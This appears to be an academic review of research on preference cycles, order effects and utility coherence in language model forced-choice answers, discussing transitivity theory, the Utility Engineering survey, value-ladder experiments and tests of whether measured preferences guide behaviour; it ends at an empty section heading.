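# Preference cycles and order effects in language model choices

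## What cycles and order effects are, and what a utility function requires

Researchers mostly study a language model's preferences by making it choose one of two options, a format that psychologists call forced choice. They then try to infer a scale of value from its answers to many such pairs. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, numbered 1 and 2, and told them to reply with the number of the morally worse one. Then they swapped the two descriptions and asked again. A model that judges by content should answer "1" in one order and "2" in the other. The models often did not. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, the swap alone changed the implied ranking of moral principles, or the points at which the answers failed to form a ranking.

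An order effect occurs when swapping the order of two options changes which one the model chooses. The cause is often position bias, a consistent tendency to favor the option in a particular position, first or last, regardless of its content.

A preference cycle is a set of choices that leads back to its start, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found one in the choices of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The model answered dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

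Cycles and order effects both cast doubt on whether a model has a utility function. A utility function assigns one number to each option, and the chooser prefers the option with the higher number. If two options have the same number, the chooser is indifferent between them.

### From a cycle to "no utility function"

According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, a utility function can represent preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same goes for "at least as good as".

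The proof is short. Give each option a score equal to the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. With the ranking A, B, C the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and they reproduce the preferences. With a cycle, each option matches itself and beats one other, so all three score 2, and the scores wrongly make the chooser indifferent. No cleverer scoring would help, as the following argument shows:

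1. The model strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. If a utility function u describes these preferences, then u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A).
3. From u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C) it follows that u(A) > u(C).
4. This contradicts u(C) > u(A), so no utility function describes the preferences.

The opening premise is the weak point, since everything after it is arithmetic and nobody observes a strict preference. Researchers observe only answers, which a model may give by chance or because of where an option appeared in the prompt.

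### The money pump

The arithmetic also doesn't settle whether anything is wrong with having cyclic preferences. The classic argument that there is something wrong is the money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version in which a university dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the added prestige outweighs the slightly lower pay, but prefers C to A, because C pays much more. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

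A candidate who knew the dean's plan in advance could avoid this. Taking B would lead to paying for A, and the candidate prefers C to that, so the candidate should take C and stop. Gustafsson concedes the point and rearranges the offers. The candidate now holds A and knows that accepting any offer ends the dealing and that three offers will come in this order: pay a small fee to keep A, swap A for B, swap A for C. The candidate would accept the last offer and take C, so the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee. The candidate pays the fee, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

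Another way out is to redescribe the options, so that "A when I could have had it for free" is a different option from A. Gustafsson replies that without some limit on redescription, any sequence of choices would count as rational. The same limit has to apply to utility functions, because otherwise no set of answers could rule one out.

Writers on AI safety have drawn a broader conclusion from stories like the dean's, that capable agents will avoid such losses and will therefore have utility functions. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem supports this conclusion. The best-known result, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, gives the conditions (axioms) under which an agent's choices fit a utility function. It does not show that an agent must obey those axioms, and it does not address exploitation. Money-pump arguments address exploitation but need further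 assumptions. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity, for example, assumes completeness. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

But this defence does not help an agent with cyclic preferences, because Thornley's proof that the policy works assumes transitive strict preferences. The objection therefore counts against the claim that capable agents must end up with utility functions, but not against the four-step argument.

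A model that gives cyclic answers in a survey may not be vulnerable to a money pump. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models are bound to have cyclic preferences because they select likely words rather than valuable actions. But Goldstein allows that the result applies mainly to separate prompts, and that a model might escape it within one continuous conversation. A survey that puts every pair in a fresh prompt can therefore show that the answers fit no single scale, but not that the model would keep paying to trade around the cycle if all the trades were in the same conversation.

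### Why random answers need their own rules

Language models usually draw their answers at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get answer A one time and B the next. People's choices vary too. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, a review of experiments on people and animals, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) insist on separating variability (wanting different things at different times) from structurally inconsistent preferences. To do that, researchers restate transitivity as a condition on choice probabilities, where P(AB) is the share of times the chooser picks A over B when asked repeatedly.

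Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least 1/2, then P(AC) is at least 1/2. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) note in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that this holds exactly when some utility function gives each option at least as high a number as any option it beats at least half the time. This makes it the natural translation of the original rule.

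Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same conditions, that P(AC) be at least as large as the larger of P(AB) and P(BC). If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the weak rule requires P(AC) to be at least 50% and the strong rule at least 80%. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out the reasoning behind the strong rule. On a single scale, the distance from A to C is at least as great as the distance from A to B or from B to C, so choosing between A and C should be at least as easy as either of the other choices.

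In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their fixed scores, so the strong rule always holds. The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language model choices in 2025, gives each option a normally distributed utility with its own mean and variance. This model guarantees only the weak rule, because a high variance in one option's utility moves its choice probabilities closer to 50%.

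Suppose a chooser has no preferences and flips a coin for each of the three pairs. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles (A over B over C over A, and the reverse), so a cycle turns up 25% of the time. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) gives the general formula for this probability as P(AB)P(BC)P(CA) + P(AC)P(CB)P(BA), where P(AB) is the rate of choosing A over B. With every rate at 1/2, it comes to 2/8. Any count of cycles has to be compared with this chance rate. With seven options, as in the moral survey, there are 35 sets of three, and a coin-flipper would produce almost nine cycles on average. Yet the coin-flipper breaks neither rule, and a utility function that gives every option the same number fits its choices perfectly.

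Repeated asking helps, but when the true choice rates are near 1/2, a small sample can easily show a majority for A over B, B over C and C over A by luck. In a famous 1969 study, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported cyclic choices among gambles, with each participant judging every pair 20 times. Regenwetter and colleagues report that when two later researchers applied the correct statistical test, only one of Tversky's violations of transitivity was significant.

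### Cycles from consistent rankings

Even a real majority cycle can come from consistent preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic advisor who picks the alumni center (A) over the library (B) in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop (C) in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. But the advisor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. The ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays, and CAB on Fridays. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the advisor makes each of these choices 2/3 of the time. In voting theory, the same pattern is called Condorcet's paradox, with three voters in place of the three weekdays.

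A chooser like this is a mixture of orderings: for each answer it draws one of several consistent rankings at random. Mixtures cannot produce just any set of rates, however. They must satisfy

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

The sum cannot exceed 1 for any single ranking, where each of the three terms is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the sum is still at most 1. An average over rankings therefore cannot exceed 1 either. The advisor's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A at a rate of 0.7 each, A would beat C at a rate of 0.3. The sum would then be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce these rates.

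The bound can also catch choosers who look orderly. Another student's advisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities line up neatly, but the sum is again 1.1. (For up to five options, checking this bound on every set of three is enough. Larger sets need further conditions.)

A majority cycle rules out a single utility function behind the pooled answers, but the answers may still come from several utility functions, each applying at different times. Chawla and colleagues interpret the cycles of language models this way. A low count of cycles is only weak evidence for a single utility function. Rubinstein and Segal prove that if a ranking of three options is drawn anew from a mixture for each pair, the choices form a cycle at most a third of the time, so most passes through the three questions will look transitive even in the worst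 case.

### Cycles from order alone

A chooser that always takes the first option it sees, whatever the options are, can produce either a cycle or a consistent ranking, depending on how the experimenter orders each pair. If it is shown (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), it picks A, then B, then C, so it appears to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the last pair is shown as (A, C) instead, it picks A, and its choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

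The usual remedy is order averaging, which means presenting each pair in both orders and pooling the answers, as Song and colleagues did with pairs of gambles. Suppose position bias adds a fixed bonus to the first option, on top of a real difference in value. Each option then gets the bonus once, so the better one still wins on average. The chooser that looks only at position now picks each option in a pair exactly half the time, which removes the false cycle but looks like indifference.

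A choice that changes with the order of the options may reflect indifference. If a utility function gives two options the same number, an agent can let position break the tie without contradicting that function. Forced choice makes such cases hard to spot because the chooser can't answer "neither". Thornley distinguishes indifference from a missing preference by making one option slightly better. For example, an agent that is indifferent between two pots, C and D, with ten dollars each should take C as soon as someone adds a dollar to it.

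The same test works for order effects. A model might pick whichever of C and D comes first, both when C holds ten dollars and when it holds eleven, yet reliably pick eleven dollars over ten from C in both orders. If the order effects were ties, D would have to be worth the same as C with ten dollars and the same as C with eleven. But the model prefers C with eleven, so no utility function fits its choices. The order of presentation has overturned a preference that the model's other answers make clear. Swapping the order of a single pair couldn't show this, because the result would also be consistent with a tie.

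### Degrees of coherence, and what coherence leaves out

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models with "if and only if" theorems from economics, because if a model passes, some objective explains its choices, and it could not fail any further test of the same answers for the same kind of rationality. Andrews counts changes of answer under rewording or reordering as violations. A model that passes all such tests could still have bad preferences, since the objective "could be terrible" and the theorems place no limit on how bad it is.

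Inconsistency also comes in degrees. When a model spends a budget on goods at various prices, economists can shrink the budgets until the contradictions in its choices disappear. The largest fraction of the budget at which this happens is an index of consistency, with a maximum of 1. Andrews reports earlier work in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, though on problems with only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the chooser. For forced choices, Chawla and colleagues average the amount by which P(AC) falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires.

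The number of cycles is a poor measure of how far a set of choices is from a consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, and a chooser who prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is that 0 beats 2, there is one cycle of three options. If it is that 0 beats 101, there are 100 such cycles. In both cases, reversing a single answer would restore a perfect ranking.

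## Large surveys of model choices: the Utility Engineering study

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked each of 23 language models to make thousands of forced choices. They concluded that the more capable models have coherent preferences, which a utility function describes well. The team, mostly from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, released the paper in February 2025 and presented a revised version at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year.

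The options were 500 short descriptions of possible events. Some are small and personal ("You receive a kayak"), some are political, such as a national carbon tax in the United States, and a few are enormous, such as an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Eighteen have open weights and five are proprietary, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers presented the model with two outcomes, A and B, as observations about the state of the world. They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to reply with only the letter. They collected ten answers with the outcomes in each order and pooled all 20. They interpret a consistent tendency to choose the same letter in both orders as a model's way of expressing indifference.

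### From answers to utilities

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair 20 times would have required nearly 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 pairs, or 7%, and used earlier answers to guide the selection. They started with random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and fitted a first set of utilities. Then they looked for new pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They asked about up to 500 of these, refitted the utilities, and repeated the process. They favored close pairs because a choice between a coffee mug and an asteroid impact adds almost no information, while a choice between a mug and a kayak helps to estimate the utility of both.

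The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, in which the probability of choosing A over B depends on the means (μ) and variances (σ²) of their two utilities:

P(AB) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose A has a mean of 1.0, B has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 0.6/1 = 0.6, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should pick A in 73% of askings. If A's variance rises to 3.5, the fraction falls to 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the probability to 62%, although A is worth as much on average as before.

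The fit has 1,000 adjustable numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. With so many, a good match to the answers used in the fit is unimpressive, so the researchers tested the utilities on randomly drawn pairs they had left out of the fit. Accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted mean.

### Fit, confidence and capability

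Accuracy rises with general capability. Across models, it has a correlation of 75.6% with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. To show what incoherent answers would look like, Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on an artificial chooser that answers "A" or "B" at random:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
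| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Logarithm of cycle probability | −1.61 | −0.484 |

Confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in a pair. A chooser with no preferences averages more than 50%, because 20 coin flips split evenly only 18% of the time. The more frequent side gets an average of 11.76 of the 20, or 58.8%. Sampling noise alone therefore accounts for the coin-flipper's 58.7%, which is the appropriate baseline for GPT-4o's 90.3%.

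Indifference between all the outcomes would explain the coin-flipper's answers perfectly, but its accuracy of 50.3% is the lowest possible score, because accuracy measures how often the winner of each pair is predicted correctly and the coin-flipper's winners are random. Accuracy therefore depends on how firm a model's preferences are as well as how consistent they are. Firmness also grows with capability, as average confidence has a correlation of 87.3% with MMLU, higher than the figure for accuracy. Part of the rise in accuracy may just reflect that larger models give steadier answers. The first version of the paper measured fit by cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low predicted probability for the answers a model gave, and found a correlation of −76.7% with MMLU. This loss also depends on firmness, since answers near 50/50 produce a high loss even when the prediction is exactly right.

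The researchers also offered the models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared the utility fitted to each gamble with the weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The gap shrinks as capability grows (a correlation of −87.4%), which is consistent with the models valuing gambles by their expected utility. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations, to predict the fitted utilities. The probes did little better than chance on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, but were nearly as accurate as the ordinary fit on the largest models tested. The utilities of large models therefore correspond to something in their activations, though a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information when it chooses.

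### How rare are cycles?

Mazeika and colleagues also measured transitivity directly. They drew random sets of three outcomes, computed the probability of a cycle, and reported that it drops below 1% for the largest models. But their chart of cycle probabilities, which uses base-ten logarithms, shows GPT-4o at −1.61, or about 2.5%. This exception matters because GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models ranked in another chart. The axis marks on the cycle chart run from −0.6 (25%) to −2.0 (1%), so any model below 1% would appear below the lowest mark.

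The coin-flipper's figure is also odd. Converted the same way, −0.484 is about 33%, but random answers should form cycles 25% of the time. Natural logarithms would fit even less well, giving 62% for the coin-flipper and 20% for GPT-4o. Sampling error could explain the 33% if the researchers drew only 100 or so triples, which would give a standard error of about four percentage points. With 1,000 triples, the standard error would be 1.4 points and a result of 33% would be practically impossible.

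The paper does not give the number of triples. The text cites an appendix for the procedure, but that appendix lists the study's limitations in the NeurIPS version and robustness checks in the February version, and neither version of it describes how the sampling worked. It is also unclear how the researchers handled ten-to-ten ties and missing pairs. They asked about only 7% of pairs, so a random triple will almost never have answers for all three of its pairs. If the researchers used only triples with complete answers, the sample would lean towards close calls, because their procedure for choosing pairs favoured those. If they filled the gaps with the fitted model's predictions, those predictions could never form a majority cycle, because a Thurstonian model always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

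The broad finding still holds, because even at 2.5%, GPT-4o's cycles are about a tenth as common as they would be by chance. But the "below 1%" figure is unreliable.

### What a good overall fit can hide

When the options range from a mug to an asteroid impact, most random triples are easy to rank. A chooser can rank those triples consistently and still have no consistent ranking among options of similar value.

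Suppose a hypothetical chooser ranks all 500 outcomes perfectly, except that a single coin flip permanently fixed its preference between any two outcomes within 25 places of each other. Its preferences are strict and stable, but those between neighbors follow no order. Only about 10% of pairs are that close, and a utility function would get half of those right by chance, so its accuracy on random held-out pairs would be about 95%, higher than GPT-4o's. A triple can form a cycle only if the middle outcome is within 25 places of both the others. This is true of 1.4% of triples, and a quarter of those do form a cycle. The chooser therefore has about 74,000 cycles, but its cycle rate is under 0.4%, below the 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the largest models.

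Mazeika and colleagues correctly argue that random answers are extremely unlikely to yield a good fit over a large set of outcomes. This rules out the view that the large models' answers are just noise, but it doesn't rule out a chooser like the one above. If GPT-4o's 8% error rate holds for all pairs, a single utility function gets about 10,000 of them wrong. Some of these will be near-ties, where a different sample of 20 answers might have reversed the majority. Others may be firm preferences that contradict the ranking, and we can't tell from the accuracy figure how many errors are of each kind. The adaptive selection favored close pairs only for fitting, and the held-out pairs used to measure the 92.0% accuracy came from the whole range.

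### Robustness to wording and context

A model might have one set of utilities for one phrasing of the question and another set for the next. To check, the researchers fitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini again under five kinds of change:

- **Language:** English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Surface form:** different capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos.
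- **Wording:** for example, "Which of these choices would you select?"
- **Labels:** Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, or 1 and 2, among others, in place of A and B.
- **Context:** long records of software engineering work placed before the question.

Mean utilities correlated strongly across all the versions. In the software test, the researchers also tracked seven outcomes at ten points in the growing record, and their utilities barely drifted. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, barely changed the means (correlations above 0.99). Changing the number of answers per pair had a somewhat larger effect for GPT-4o.

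A model's utilities change when it plays a different person. The researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, and the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. High correlations under changes that shouldn't matter were therefore not guaranteed, and they show that the default utilities are stable under those changes.

But a correlation over a wide range of outcomes, like overall accuracy, reveals little about choices between outcomes of similar value. If you cut a ranking of 500 outcomes into ten blocks of 50 and shuffle each block at random, the new ranking still has a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. The checks show that translating the question leaves the broad order of outcomes intact, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it changes these close choices. Both models also come from one company, so the checks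 don't establish the same stability for the other 21.

### Do stated choices guide behavior?

Some of the fitted utilities are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's utilities imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. How much this matters depends on whether the utilities influence anything besides answers to forced choices.

Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so in over 60% of questions, and this rate has a correlation of 87.3% with MMLU scores. This shows that the utilities carry over to a different question format. But the answers are still statements about hypothetical choices, with no real consequences.

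Researchers who study people have long objected that forced-choice answers measure what someone says when asked, which may differ from what they would do. The same objection applies here. A person who rejects the whole question still has to pick a letter. The prompt is also ambiguous because it asks about observations, so a model might compare how welcome two pieces of news would be instead of deciding which of two things should happen. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the prompt sets no shared starting point. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to the news of a cure because of that belief, not because of its values. Meaningless answers would not predict held-out choices 92% of the time, but this accuracy does not show how far the preferences extend beyond the survey.

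Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the survey method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and set. By the standard of the earlier study, these models have very coherent preferences.

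The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three judge models, which did not see the promised outcomes, compared the two texts in both orders.

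The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of 8,400 such comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out two explanations for this null result, that the models always write equally well and that the judges can't see the difference. When they added an instruction to make a special effort, the resulting text won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. When the promised outcome was plainly harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no cause, even after the researchers removed refusals. This result makes it hard to argue that the models ignored the sponsor or dismissed the competition as fiction.

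The experiment is good evidence that a preference measured by forced choice does not work as an incentive for these models, at least on writing tasks. A small effect remains possible, particularly for grant abstracts, where the interval reaches 58.3%. Effort may also be a poor test of whether preferences affect behavior, because developers train models to write well whatever is at stake. A preference could affect which of two actions a model takes without changing the quality of its essays. Zhou and Ackerman cite experiments by Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, that fit this pattern. Models' measured preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

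## Experiments designed to find preference cycles

Researchers looking for cycles use options that are close in value, or that are better in one respect and worse in another, rather than surveying a wide range of outcomes.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known options of this kind come from Tversky's 1969 study of people. One of his sets has five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (A) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (E). Each step from A to E adds 1/24 to the chance of winning and takes 25 cents off the prize. Tversky expected some people to ignore such a small difference in probability and take the larger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. The difference in probability between A and E is too large to ignore, so the same people would choose E over A, which completes the cycle.

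Song and colleagues gave three of Tversky's sets of gambles and two later ones to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Five were base models, which continue a text, and five were chat or instruct models, which were trained further to respond to users. The researchers wrote each pair of gambles in six formats, presented it in both orders, and repeated each question with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first.

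For each combination of model, gamble set and format, the researchers calculated two Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. One tested weak stochastic transitivity and the other tested a mixture of orderings, each against an alternative that allows any choice rates. A value below 0.316 counted as substantial evidence against transitivity. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were that low, ten for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

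People are also mostly transitive in tests of this kind. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of apparently intransitive people and animals, and found that many of the data sets fit a mixture of consistent rankings. But the Llama models are only loosely comparable to Tversky's participants. He selected people who had shown signs of cycling in a preliminary session. He also showed them probabilities as shaded sectors of a wheel, which made small differences easy to overlook, whereas the Llama models got exact fractions or percentages.

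A model with no preferences would also have passed. Because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders, a model that always answered "1" would have a rate of 1/2 for every pair, which is well within the mixture's limits. Only 5% of all possible sets of rates for five options satisfy the mixture's conditions, so the Bayes factor in favor of the mixture would approach 1/0.05, or 20. The Bayes factor for the weak rule would stay near 1, because rates of exactly 1/2 are on that rule's boundary.

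The base models' results did consistently favor the mixture, so these models may have avoided cycles only because they had no firm preferences among the gambles. Song and colleagues don't report the choice rates that would settle this.

### Value ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for cycles by improving one option a little at a time. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* survey as seven-step "value ladders", each with the original outcome in the middle. In one ladder, the lowest step (T1) is a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, the middle step (T4) is "A human is happy for ten minutes", and the top step (T7) is the person being happier than ever before. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, in part by sorting the seven steps into order, and the researchers kept the 100 of 146 that passed every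 check.

The researchers tested 16 configurations of models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. Given two steps of the same ladder, the models chose the higher one 97.3% of the time. The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven steps over one alternative. If a model prefers T4 to T3, it should choose T4 over any given alternative at least as often as it chooses T3. On average, 59.5% of the curves rose or stayed level at every step, ranging from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

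*Incoherent Values?*, an online presentation from the researchers' lab, MINT, gives an example in which the fixed alternative is saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose ten minutes of human happiness over the alligator less often at T4 than at T3, and less often at T7 than at T6, so it chose ordinary happiness over the alligator less often than it chose mild happiness.

MINT describes such a fall as a cycle in which the model prefers T4 to T3, T3 to the alligator, and the alligator to T4, but this is true only if the choice rate falls from above 50% to below it. If a model chooses T3 over the alligator 60% of the time and T4 over the alligator 40% of the time, its majority choices form a cycle. If the rates are 90% and 80%, the model still usually chooses both T3 and T4 over the alligator, and its majority choices fit the ranking T4, T3, alligator. The fall from 90% to 80% violates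 strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to choose T4 over the alligator at least 90% of the time, but it doesn't rule out a utility function.

Chance can also produce a fall. If a model's true rates at two neighboring steps are 60% and 65%, and the 20 answers at each step are independent draws, the step with the lower true rate will show the higher observed rate about 31% of the time. A curve has six pairs of neighboring steps, so a model with steadily rising true rates could easily fail.

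Ajayi and colleagues define checks for both problems in an appendix. They resample the answers to see whether noise could explain a curve's falls, count the falls that are too large for sampling error, and flag curves that cross one half more than once. But they report no results from these checks, so the 59.5% is not adjusted for either problem. The last check would miss a curve that crosses one half once, on the way down, which is enough for a cycle.

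Random variation may matter less than the 31% suggests, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give the same answer nearly every time. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of choices between films, the average consistency of eight models at this setting was between 96% and 100%, so ten repetitions in the same order provide little more information than one. A fall from 100% to 50% would usually mean that the model had started to choose by position rather than that it now preferred the alternative. The headline score counts this the same as a fall from 100% to 0%, or from 20 wins out of 20 to 19.

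The score also counts a flat curve as a success, although the researchers call it "strict monotonicity". A model that never chooses the ladder's option gets seven zeros and passes. This may be coherent, since the alternative may be better than every step, but a flat curve is little evidence of whether the model's choices respond to the steps. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat curves. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest figure of all. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had such a trend in 86.1% of its curves but scored only 25.3%.

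### Size, reasoning and post-training

Six models took the ladder test both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models, especially the GPT-5.4 models, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by almost nine points. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence increases with capability.

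Another experiment, in which models had to carry out the tasks they chose, supports that claim. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of Quora questions and had them choose one from each pair to answer. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Strong position bias can create cycles, so the researchers repeated the analysis without the six most biased models, and the correlation was still −0.60. For professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

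The two studies measure different things, so they don't directly conflict. Wang and colleagues counted cycles among separate questions, many of which differ a lot in appeal, while the ladder score penalizes any fall between near-identical options. A more capable model could have fewer cycles among separate questions and still make small errors on the ladders.

Because GLM-4.5 Base scored low, MINT suggests that post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant) makes values more coherent. MINT also presents the result as strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many personas, from which post-training selects. But the researchers scored this model differently, using the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so this model's curve could contain tiny falls where another model's would be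 level.

The direction of the base model's choices is also unclear. The paper's appendix reports a strong trend towards the worse steps, but in the results table, 87.4% of the model's curves passed a test that the appendix describes as detecting only upward trends. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the 10.1% is poor evidence about base models in general.

### Several rankings in one model

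Chawla and colleagues tested whether inconsistent choices come from a single ranking plus noise. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items: choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma (the runaway-car scenarios), the city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The models compared all 1,225 pairs of items in each task. Each pair appeared under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

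The statistical test has four steps:

1. Give each item a score equal to its average rate of winning against the other 49.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the choice rate for a pair from the gap between the two scores. The curve can have any shape, as long as a larger gap never predicts a lower rate for the higher-scoring item.
3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, and measure how far each one falls short of strong stochastic transitivity.
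4. Check whether the real answers fall short by more than the simulated ones.

The researchers found preference cycles in nearly every combination of model and task, including when they analyzed each wording and order separately. They concluded that no single ranking could explain the choices, even with random noise in each item's value, if that noise was independent and had the same distribution for every item.

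The condition about identical noise is essential. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is false if the options have unequal variances, as they can in the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The formula from the previous section gives these rates:

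- P(AB) = Φ(1/√0.02) ≈ 1.00
- P(BC) = Φ(1/√100.01) ≈ 0.54
- P(AC) = Φ(2/√100.01) ≈ 0.58

P(AC) is far below P(AB), which breaks the strong rule. Yet a single utility model generated all three rates, and the majority choices follow the ranking A, B, C.

The test therefore doesn't rule out the model used in *Utility Engineering*, though a real majority cycle would. The cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman is an example, but Chawla and colleagues do not report how many such cycles they found. They say in their appendix that they will give results for weak stochastic transitivity, but the results table covers only strong stochastic transitivity and a different measure of cyclicity.

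### Does a mixture explain the inconsistencies?

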